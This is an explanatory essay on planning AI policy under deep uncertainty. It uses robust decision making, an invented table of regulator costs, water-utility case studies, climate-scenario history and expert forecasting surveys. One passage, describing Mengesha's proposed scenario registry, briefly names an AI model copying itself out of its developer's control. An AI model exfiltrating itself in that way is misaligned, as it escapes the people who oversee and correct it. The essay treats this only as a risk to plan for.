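Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on the question of how the world could grow richer over the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They simulated a series of environmental policies and judged the results by four sets of values. No fixed policy was robust. The best policy they found sets environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusts every year to reach them, unless the cost becomes too high. Other RAND experts then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the policy against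 those too. The team presented this as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations, but the result is typical of the method, in which plans that can change are often more robust than fixed ones.

### A regulator in four futures

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government is deciding whether to set up a regulator that can test advanced AI systems. It could wait, build the full regulator now, or follow a staged plan, hiring a small team now and expanding it if AI progress passes an agreed point. The futures are the four OECD classes, with any stall or slowdown starting from now. The costs combine government spending and the harm the government fails to prevent, and the regret is in brackets.

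| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 5 (0) | 30 (25) | 100 (40) | 40 |
| Build now | 20 (20) | 15 (10) | 5 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 |
| Staged plan | 10 (10) | 10 (5) | 12 (7) | 65 (5) | 10 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the lowest cost of any listed plan in that future. If progress continues, building now costs 5, which is the lowest, and waiting costs 30, so waiting has a regret of 25.

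The staged plan isn't the cheapest in any of the four futures, so a planner who names one trajectory and then chooses the cheapest plan for it will never choose the staged plan. That planner will wait if the trajectory is "stalls" or "slows", and build now if it is "continues" or "accelerates". Yet the staged plan's largest regret is half that of building now and a quarter that of waiting.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed around 1950 that people choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues borrow his idea of regret but don't follow the rule strictly. They warn that under this rule one very unlikely disaster can decide the result, and a view held by one person can count as much as a view held by a hundred. They look instead for plans whose regret stays small across most futures. They also accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. A start-up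 founder with little to lose may prefer a plan that fails in most futures but makes a fortune in one.

Suppose an adviser now gives "stalls" a probability of 30%, "slows" 20%, "continues" 35% and "accelerates" 15%. The probability-weighted average cost is 18.95 for the staged plan, 19.75 for building now and 26.5 for waiting. A planner who prepares only for "continues", the most likely trajectory, will build now, which costs just 0.8 more on average than the staged plan.

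That small loss depends on luck. If new evidence led the adviser to move just six percentage points from "continues" to "stalls", "stalls" would become the most likely trajectory, and the same planner would switch from building a regulator to doing nothing. The average loss from waiting would then be 24.7, against 18.83 for the staged plan.

The staged plan isn't always the cheapest on average. If the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, building now costs 19.5, the staged plan 22 and waiting 36. To find where the choice changes, compare the two cheaper plans one future at a time. The staged plan costs 10 less than building now if progress stalls and 5 less if it slows. It costs 7 more if progress continues and 5 more if it accelerates. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of the four futures in the order of the table, the staged plan is cheaper on average when

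10*p*₁ + 5*p*₂ > 7*p*₃ + 5*p*₄.

With the first set of probabilities, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.2. With the second set, they are 2 and 4.5. By the same calculation, the staged plan does better than waiting when 18*p*₃ + 35*p*₄ is greater than 10*p*₁ + 5*p*₂.

If ministers accept the adviser's first estimates of how likely "stalls" is compared with "slows", and "continues" compared with "accelerates", their choice depends only on the combined chance of "stalls" and "slows". The staged plan is cheapest if that chance is between about 44% and 74%. The government should build now if the chance is lower and wait if it is higher. A minister who puts the chance at 50% and one who puts it at 70% should therefore choose the same plan, even though they disagree about the future of AI.

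If the government rules out a stall, the condition implies that the staged plan is cheaper than building now only if "slows" has a probability above 50%, and sometimes the probability must be higher. So an adviser convinced by the signs of acceleration in late 2026 should recommend building now, at least with these costs.

One weakness of regret is that, unlike average cost, it depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, a law that bans advanced AI systems until the government has approved each one. It costs 60 if progress stalls, 50 if it slows, 40 if it continues and 20 if it accelerates. The lowest cost under "accelerates" falls from 60 to 20, so the largest regret of building now rises to 40 and that of the staged plan to 45. The ban has a largest regret of 60, so nobody following Savage's rule would choose it, but adding it to the list moves building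 now ahead of the staged plan.

A lobbyist could use this to change a ministry's decision by proposing a plan nobody wants. The ministry can protect itself by removing the plans no one would choose and checking whether the result changes. Here it does, so the ministers need to decide whether a ban is a real option.

The comparison also depends on which futures are listed. The table, like the 2026 British scenarios, leaves out a future in which AI is very capable but little used. In that future a full regulator might have little to do, and building now would look worse than it does in the table.

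### Signposts and staged plans

The staged plan depends on a *signpost*, an observable event that the government chooses in advance as the trigger for changing its plan. Signposts are part of assumption-based planning, an older RAND method that James Dewar developed to find the weak points in existing plans. The method also uses *hedging actions*, which limit the damage if things go badly, and *shaping actions*, which make a good future more likely. The small team in the example is a hedging action.

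A signpost has to appear early enough for the government to act on it. Suppose that expanding the regulator takes 18 months, and that the government needs the full regulator by the time AI can complete software tasks that take a person a month. The two extrapolations of METR's trend put that point around the start of 2027 and in spring 2028. To be ready, the government would have had to begin expanding in mid-2025 or in autumn 2026. Both dates have passed, so it would have to start both stages at once, which amounts to building now. Software tasks are a rough guide to when a regulator is needed, but the same calculation applies to any other threshold.

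The staged plan quickly loses its advantage if the signpost comes too late. Suppose a late expansion raises the staged plan's cost under "accelerates" from 65 to 95. With the adviser's first set of probabilities, the staged plan is only 0.8 cheaper on average than building now before allowing for a late signpost, and it loses that lead if the chance of a late signpost is above about 18%. If the government treats a late signpost as a separate future, the staged plan's largest regret rises to 35, compared with 20 for building now.

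The signpost also has to distinguish one trajectory from another. Capability tests can't yet do this for the two slow British scenarios, because they slow only after 2028. A capability test can also raise a false alarm if firms aren't using the AI. Monthly figures on adoption and job losses are a better guide to actual effects, but they arrive later. A government may therefore want an early signpost for cheap steps, such as training inspectors, and a later one for expensive steps.

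Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, writes that when a threshold is wrong, false alarms damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Data collection also has to continue, and without steady funding and skilled staff, Mengesha writes, monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

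The government then needs permission to act when the signpost appears. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015), a set of case studies of water suppliers, describes how United Utilities in north-west England dealt with this. The company needs a licence to take water from rivers and the ground, and changing the licence in a drought could take too long. It asked its regulator for a licence with several levels, so that it could switch quickly between them. A ministry could similarly ask parliament to approve in advance the money for a larger AI regulator, to be spent only if the signpost appears.

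United Utilities also found that its need for new investment depended on which climate projection it used. Its official plan used the median projection, under which it would have enough water until 2040 without new investment. At the 75th percentile, it would need some new supplies by 2020. The company doubted that the climate models were good enough to make the median much more trustworthy than the 75th percentile, and began to plan for a range of projections.

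### Three ways to present a water plan

The best-documented comparison of robust decision making with other planning methods comes from the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling more than six times as much waste water by 2025. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but it hadn't considered climate change.

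*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes four workshops that RAND researchers held with the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. The first three workshops compared ways of presenting the same uncertainty, and the researchers surveyed participants throughout.

| Presentation | What it showed | How participants responded |
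|---|---|---|
| Traditional scenarios | Four futures, combining a wetter or drier climate with recycling and groundwater goals that the agency meets or misses; shortages in up to 42% of years | Easiest to understand |
| Probabilities | A 7% chance of a shortage if the agency meets its goals | Rejected early, because they didn't believe the probabilities |
| Robust decision making | The conditions that make the plan fail, from hundreds of model runs | Slightly more useful, but hard to explain |

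The probabilities came from 21 climate models, which the researchers weighted by how well each reproduced the past climate and how closely it agreed with the others. This was a much stronger basis than any forecast of AI in 2030 has, but the participants didn't trust the result. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) reports that they strongly agreed that they could use the robust analysis in planning and strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain to decision-makers.

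RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) tested the agency's plan in 200 futures in which rainfall declined. The plan failed in a given future if supplying water and covering shortages over 35 years would cost more than $3.75 billion, about 20% above what the agency expected. It failed in nearly 120 of them. This doesn't mean that it had a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers had left out every future with more rain and had chosen the rest to cover the possibilities, not to reflect how likely they were.

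Three conditions together accounted for about 70% of the failures: a sharp drop in rainfall, a large reduction in importable water due to climate change, and less water seeping into the groundwater basin. The researchers compared the existing plan with eight alternatives. Some took extra steps immediately and never changed. Others used a signpost, adding steps later if the agency's spare supply, averaged over five years, fell below a set level.

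Adding steps to the existing plan in this way cut the failures from about 120 to 30, and taking every extra step immediately removed almost all of them. The agency was lucky that acting early also saved money, because recycled water and conservation were cheaper than imports. The model left out the staff time and political support that so many projects at once would need, so the agency might still have preferred to stage them.

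After the fourth workshop, 40% of participants thought a bad climate outcome for the agency was more likely than they had previously thought, and 75% were more confident in the planners' ability to manage the effects. This is encouraging, since people who hear about a serious risk could easily conclude that nothing will help. But the researchers who developed the method also ran the workshops and the surveys. The agency's general manager at the time, Richard Atwater, wasn't sure whether support for the plan grew because of the analysis or because a respected organisation had led the discussions.

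Accounts of what the agency did next are hard to reconcile. Lempert says the analysis helped it decide to invest more in efficiency immediately. Raucher and colleagues also report that it invested more in recycled water and desalinated groundwater because of the results. Yet they write that it chose ordinary scenario planning for future work, because robust decision making was harder and more expensive and the additional analysis hadn't changed the final decision. The results may have persuaded the agency to do sooner what it already intended to do. Inland Empire Utilities Agency's later long-term plan, the *2015 IRP* (2015), still has a RAND memo on climate resilience in its appendices.

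The agency also complained that when the researchers widened the analysis to more than 2,000 futures, they could no longer find a short list of conditions that caused the failures, so the agency didn't know what to monitor. Including more futures makes analysts less likely to miss a danger, but it can also leave them without a clear warning sign to monitor.

The larger Metropolitan Water District of Southern California had better results. It used the method for its 2010 plan and ran thousands of cases. Climate change alone didn't threaten the plan, but it did when combined with other problems, such as unusually high growth in demand. The district used these combinations to choose signposts it could monitor. It had already spent decades developing a detailed model of its water system, and one of its managers said that starting from scratch would have been very expensive. RAND has since done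 similar work elsewhere in the region. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities* (Miro 2022) describes one such study, of water plans in San Bernardino, which used 1,872 futures and had its own signposts.

### Little use in AI policy so far

Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision analysis of an AI policy, with a model and many computed futures. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, reports finding many probabilistic forecasts in recent work on AI governance but no computer modelling of this kind.

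Mengesha makes the fullest case for using the method. AI companies already have triggers for tighter safety measures, but these mostly cover one company and one type of danger at a time. They don't cover cases such as an AI model copying itself out of its developer's control but then failing to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance when they would act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could lose a deposit. The registry would make signposts and second stages visible to everyone who depends on them. The proposal is for handling crises, though, and Mengesha doesn't use a model to compare policies.

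Other recent work shares parts of the approach. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and expand later, with rules that respond to changing conditions. This is close to a staged plan. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six broad strategies and several "no-regret" steps that could begin any of them. A no-regret step is worth taking in every future, a stricter standard than robustness. No plan in the regulator example meets it, since each has some regret in at least two futures.

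*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closest to testing policies in large numbers of futures. It uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios, so it can cover many futures with little effort. But the evaluations are an AI model's judgements rather than calculations from known relationships, and if the model has a blind spot, adding more scenarios probably won't correct it.

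The main obstacle is that models of AI's effects are weak. The water agency's analysts could calculate how much water would be left if rainfall declined and demand rose, because water that goes in must either be stored or come out. No similar law links AI's abilities to the number of jobs it displaces or the harm it does.

Lempert and colleagues have a partial answer. They count disagreement about how the world works as part of deep uncertainty, so analysts can test each plan against several rival models as well as many futures. If a plan does well both in a model where AI replaces workers and in one where it mostly helps them, the ministry needn't decide which model is right. This works only if at least one of the models is roughly correct, and nobody can confirm that yet.

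A ministry can use the basic idea without a computer. Raucher and colleagues conclude that utilities can follow the principles without extensive modelling, and a few officials could make a table like the regulator's in a day or two. The costs would be guesses, but the officials can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the choice. With the adviser's first set of probabilities, the staged plan is cheapest on average only while its cost under "continues" stays below about 14.3, and the estimate in the table is 12. Its largest regret stays lower than the other plans' until that cost passes 25. If the officials think their estimate could easily be wrong by three or four units, they shouldn't choose the staged plan for its average cost, but they could still reasonably choose it to avoid a large mistake.

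## When to list trajectories and when to rank them

The invented table for an AI regulator let ministers who disagreed about AI choose the same plan, but they still had to judge whether the chance of a stall or slowdown was between 44% and 74%. An adviser who only lists trajectories or only names the most likely one can't help them judge that. For each decision, planners therefore have to work out how much they need to know about likelihood.

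### The two arguments

The argument for listing has three premises:

- Nobody knows the probabilities of AI trajectories.
- Readers who see a number will believe that somebody does.
- The likelihood of a trajectory depends partly on what the decision-maker does, so an adviser can't report it as a fixed fact.

If these conditions hold, advisers should describe the plausible trajectories without giving odds. Ignorance alone wouldn't justify leaving out the odds, because a rough estimate can still be better than none. Either the numbers must also do some harm, or the decision-maker must have real influence.

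The argument for ranking has three premises too:

- Money and time are limited, so planners have to prepare more for some trajectories than for others.
- Readers who receive no odds make up their own.
- No outcome can prove an unranked list wrong, so nobody learns from it.

If these hold, advisers should give odds, provided that their odds are better than the ones readers would make up.

### Twenty-five years of climate scenarios

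Climate scientists have tried listing trajectories on a large scale. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenario writers grouped them into four families, assumed no new climate policy, and called them all equally valid without assigning probabilities. The next year the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

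Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that a government can't judge how dangerous climate change is without some idea of whether 1.4°C or 5.8°C of warming is more likely. If the scientists didn't estimate this, he argued, less informed readers would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in July that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can rerun a century of population growth, technology and politics. They feared that expert odds would hide the uncertainty behind opinions that only looked scientific.

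Readers soon supplied their own odds. That same July, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated in *Science* that, without policies to limit it, warming had a 90% chance of falling between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Their calculation needed a probability for each emissions scenario, so they treated all the scenarios as equally likely. This made the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind the scenario writers happened to include. One family in the full set had 17 scenarios and another had six, so equal weights made the first family almost three times as likely as the second.

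A larger misreading followed after climate researchers adopted four new pathways around 2011, again without probabilities. They named the highest one RCP8.5 because it would cause 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating by 2100. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many scientists, officials and journalists presented this pathway as "business as usual", although it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. RCP8.5 would require about five times as much coal use by 2100 and lead to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case and to start estimating how likely scenarios are.

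The mistake had other causes besides the missing odds. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so readers who wanted to know what would happen if governments did nothing had no other choice. Its developers had described it as a conservative version of business as usual. Some scientists also still defended it, including Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, who pointed out in 2020 that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway.

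Expert odds might also have been wrong. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues found that emissions had grown faster since 2000 than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios. Experts who ranked the scenarios that year might well have put those with the highest emissions near the top, shortly before cheap solar power and slower growth in coal use made such emissions less likely. But experts who publish odds can revise them. The IPCC had published none, and none of its reports described the likelihood of such high emissions as low until 2021.

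The climate case is good evidence that readers who receive no odds make up their own, and do it badly, but it is weaker evidence that experts would have done much better. It also partly supports Grübler and Nakicenovic, because governments' climate policies helped make the highest scenarios less likely.

### Words, numbers and accuracy

Advisers who avoid numbers still convey odds through their words. In 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Sherman Kent what this meant, he said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

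"Plausible" is just as vague. Hobbs and colleagues apply the word to all four AI trajectories in their OECD paper, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does the same in its summary of them. One minister could take it to mean 5% and another 40%.

Vague words have led to serious misunderstandings. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe one that preceded the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. American military chiefs privately thought the Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

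Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact numbers make forecasts more accurate, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had only a few phrases to choose from. With three equal bands, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83%. They then measured how much the average squared error rose. *Superforecasters* are the most accurate 2% of participants each year.

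| Scale | Bands | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "we judge" | 2 | 31% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal bands | 7 | 2% | 40% |
| Official American scale of seven bands | 7 | 0.7% | 6% |

For most forecasters, the official scale was almost as accurate as exact percentages. So an adviser who dislikes percentages can use words, as long as everyone knows which range each word covers. An unranked list is cruder than any scale in the table. On a yes-or-no question, it amounts to answering 50% every time, which always gives a squared error of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.153 for the volunteers' own numbers.

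People's judgements about unique political events clearly contained information, which weakens the premise that nobody knows the probabilities. But the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so we can't tell from the data whether exact odds for AI in 2030 are more useful than rough ones.

In a separate experiment, reported in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the premise that numbers mislead by giving national security professionals probabilities in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numerical odds expect. However, when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate.

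These were survey answers, not real decisions, but they suggest that producing numerical odds is more dangerous than reading them. A ministry could reduce that danger by taking its odds from forecasters with a measured record instead of asking senior officials to come up with them in a meeting.

### When the decision changes the odds

The premise about influence is the strongest of the three. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced a new AI Futures Project scenario, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In their "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build superintelligence. Companies make their AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. They say superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted.

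An American president who asked how likely superintelligence was by 2030 would therefore be asking partly about the president's own decision. Suppose an adviser sees a 60% chance without an agreement and a 15% chance with one, and thinks the president has a one in three chance of signing. The overall chance is two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 15%, or 45%. An investor can use this overall figure, but it doesn't help the president, who needs the two separate chances because the 45-point difference between them is the main reason to sign.

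So an adviser shouldn't give the president a single overall probability, but can still give one for each option. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on such judgements. It recommends that its plan be adopted, without predicting that it will be, but it does predict the effects that would follow. The project also compares Plan A with four other American responses, which requires judging how likely each is to work. Kokotajlo's announcement even roughly estimates whether governments will adopt the plan, calling it "plausible enough to aim for".

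Some readers doubt that estimate. One commenter on the announcement thought the scenario assumed that politicians would come to share its authors' view of AI, and complained that it left out a simpler possibility, an American government takeover of the AI companies. Even a list of options can leave one out, so a scenario presented as a recommendation is still open to the usual objections to scenario sets.

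Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a policy separately and combine it with a forecast that assumes no such policy. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast AI progress on the assumption that nobody would deliberately slow it down by much. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, then estimated a 19% chance that a deliberate slowdown would delay the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts, and that the delay would be a year or more. Oscar reports this estimate in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Combining the two forecasts makes the median arrival date seven to nine months later.

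The combined forecast assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI advances. That's doubtful, since governments seem more likely to step in if progress frightens them. If so, a slowdown would mostly delay the earliest arrivals. But the two-part forecast is still useful because different readers need different parts of it. A small country can plan around the combined date, while the American government should use the forecast without a slowdown to consider whether it wants one.

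Forecasts that depend on a choice are hard to check, because only one of the options is taken. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. The first open challenge on his list is whether they can handle questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" Good odds on ordinary questions are now easy to get, but it isn't clear that the same is true of the conditional odds a powerful government most needs.

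Most planners have little influence over the pace of AI. A labour ministry can change how many displaced call-centre workers find new jobs, but not when the technology arrives. An adviser can therefore give the ministry odds on the arrival date and use conditional forecasts only for the effects of retraining.

### The expert panel's odds

Several groups have put odds on AI trajectories, and their experience shows that the questions need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025), the institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

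A reader pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The difference can be large. An expert might feel certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow and another quarter to call it rapid. That expert would answer 25% slow, 50% moderate and 25% rapid. These answers reflect only uncertainty about how other people will describe the progress, but they look like odds from someone very unsure about AI.

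The newest odds on such scenarios come from a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), run from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave probabilities for three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Some respondents' probabilities didn't add up to 100%, a mistake Tetlock's experts also made. The researchers asked these respondents to correct their answers.

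| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These odds are already dated. In February 2026, by METR's measure, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. That roughly meets the slow scenario's standard for software, nearly five years early. METR's tasks are probably tidier than real freelance jobs, and the scenario also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. Even so, this is a reason to move some of the table's probability towards faster progress.

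LEAP's tenth and newest wave, in June and July 2026, covered what would happen if progress were slow or rapid but included no new odds on the scenarios themselves. The eighth wave, in April and May, updated a related forecast of how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, the "technology of the century", 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

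Forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The people who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

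LEAP's own forecasts fit this pattern. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model could manage 3.1 hours. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one in September 2026.

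Both results came at the early end of what the experts expected. This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, since the benchmark forecast could still turn out to be about right, and an event in 2026 is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040. If the errors keep going in the same direction, planners can correct for them, for example by treating the panel's median as somewhat late.

An unranked list gives planners no probabilities to correct. Hobbs and colleagues called it plausible that AI would stall at its late-2025 level, and AI passed that level within months. Nobody can say whether they were wrong, because they never said whether "plausible" meant 2% or 40%. A list can still fail by leaving out the future that happens, as the British one would if AI progress stopped tomorrow, but it can't be more or less accurate about the futures it includes.

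The panel's results give less support to the premise that limited resources call for a ranking. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With the economists' odds for the two scenarios, slow progress contributes about 0.8 percentage points of risk (38.6% of 2%) and rapid progress 1.4 (14% of 10%). The estimates come from different groups, so this is only an illustration. But a ministry that spent its money in order of likelihood would put rapid progress last, even though it contributes more of the risk than slow progress.

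### Scenarios that can't add up to 100%

The five British scenarios overlap, so anyone who wants to assign them probabilities must first redefine them to make every possible future belong to exactly one.

LEAP's "best match" question is one way to do this. A panel could vote in 2030 on which British scenario came closest to events, and forecasters could estimate the result today. But even the closest scenario may not match events well. If AI progress stopped completely, the panel would probably choose Slow Burn, although AI keeps improving in that scenario.

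An adviser can also sort futures by a few measurable outcomes. The Government Office for Science defines its three trajectories by whether AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The adviser could set a boundary between each trajectory and the next, then split each trajectory by whether AI displaces, say, more than 5% of workers. This gives six categories that cover every possible future and don't overlap.

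| | Fewer workers displaced | More workers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| Continued | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | No scenario | Take-Off |

The one empty box would hold the future that the 2026 update left out, in which AI is very capable but little used. The boxes also omit most of what makes the scenarios useful, such as the state of cyber defences or cooperation between countries. A ministry would do best to use the scenarios to test its plans and the boxes to estimate the odds.

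The OECD's classes come closer to allowing probabilities because they all describe the pace of progress, but they leave gaps. AI manages tasks of hours or days if progress slows and tasks of a month if it continues, so a system that could handle two weeks of work would fit neither class. Hobbs and colleagues also chart the classes by the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. Fixed boundaries on that scale, perhaps at one day, ten days and three months, would turn the four classes into four outcomes that can't overlap.

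### Between a bare list and full odds

Planners often need much less than a full set of probabilities, and sometimes they need none. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for global life satisfaction in 2040 was about 5.5 to 5.6 out of 10 in most groups, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. A planner concerned only with that figure doesn't need to know how likely each pace of AI progress is. But the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, so a health agency has good reason to ask which is more likely.

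If the trajectory does matter, an adviser can give a range of probabilities. The middle half of Karger and colleagues' AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. The ministry can compare its plans at both ends of that range. If the same plan is best at both, the experts' disagreement doesn't matter. It would matter in the regulator example, because the best plan changes at 44%, which is within the range.

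A *partial ordering* ranks only the trajectories whose order is clear. All the groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed thought rapid progress was the least likely, but economists ranked moderate progress first and superforecasters ranked slow progress first. An adviser could therefore have ranked rapid progress last and left slow and moderate progress unranked.

If a ranking puts the most dangerous of three trajectories last, that trajectory can still have a probability of up to one in three, which is too high to ignore. But an ordering is sometimes enough. Suppose a training scheme gains a region 8 units if AI progress continues and loses it 5 if progress slows. If these are the only two possibilities and continued progress is at least as likely as a slowdown, the scheme gains at least 1.5 units on average, so planners don't need to settle whether the chance of continued progress is 55%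 or 75%.

The simplest approach is to ask only whether a trajectory is likely enough to change the decision, using the kind of threshold that robust decision making calculates. In 1962, Kent's colleagues could have asked how likely Soviet missiles in Cuba had to be to justify the risk of another flight over western Cuba. If losing a spy plane was far less serious than missing the missiles, the answer might have been 2% or 3%. Analysts who read "highly unlikely" as 5% and those who read it as 15% would then have agreed that a plane should go.

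A threshold also divides the work between minister and adviser as Tetlock and Mellers recommend. A threshold works badly if the estimates fall on both sides of it. Even then, the two plans usually do about equally well on average near the threshold, so the choice between them matters less than it seems.

### Tests for a given decision

Five features of a decision help to show what kind of advice it needs.

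| Test | Odds help more if | A list helps more if |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Events will settle the question within a year or two | The plan has to last for many years |
| Reversibility | The planner can change course when the odds change | The planner can't undo the decision |
| Inequality of losses | Mistakes cost about the same in every trajectory | One unlikely trajectory would cost far more than the others |
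| Track record | Forecasters have results on similar questions | Nobody has forecast anything similar |
| Influence | The planner can't affect which trajectory happens | The planner's choice changes the odds |

The tests can conflict. Unequal losses are a reason to distrust a simple ranking, but they also make good probability estimates more valuable, because a planner needs to know whether a disastrous trajectory has a 1% or a 10% chance.

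A government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has to decide how much to spend in 2027 on longer and harder tests. Events will show within months whether it needs them, and it can change its spending the year after. Forecasters have a track record on benchmark questions, though they are known to underestimate the speed of progress, and the institute has little influence over the models it will receive. All of this favours assigning odds to the trajectories. The only factor against it is that spending too much and spending too little would cause unequal losses, and the institute can easily handle that by setting a probability threshold for spending more.

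Suppose harder tests cost $2 million, and missing a dangerous ability because the existing tests are too easy would do $10 million of damage. The institute should pay for the harder tests if there is more than a 20% chance that models will outgrow the existing ones and it will miss such an ability as a result. Its forecasters can estimate that chance and find out within the year how accurate the estimate was. If the institute had designed its tests in April 2026 around the experts' median of 3.4 hours, one model would almost have outgrown them by May, so the institute should plan for the faster end of the range.

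A parliament is deciding which AI systems a new law should cover until 2037. Nobody has a track record on ten-year questions about AI. If the country is large, the law may change how fast AI advances, so advisers can't give parliament a single probability for each trajectory. The outcome that forecasters consider likeliest can also change before a bill passes. When LEAP first asked superforecasters which outcome was likeliest for AI in 2040, their most common answer was "technology of the decade", on a par with credit cards. Nine months later it was "technology of the century".

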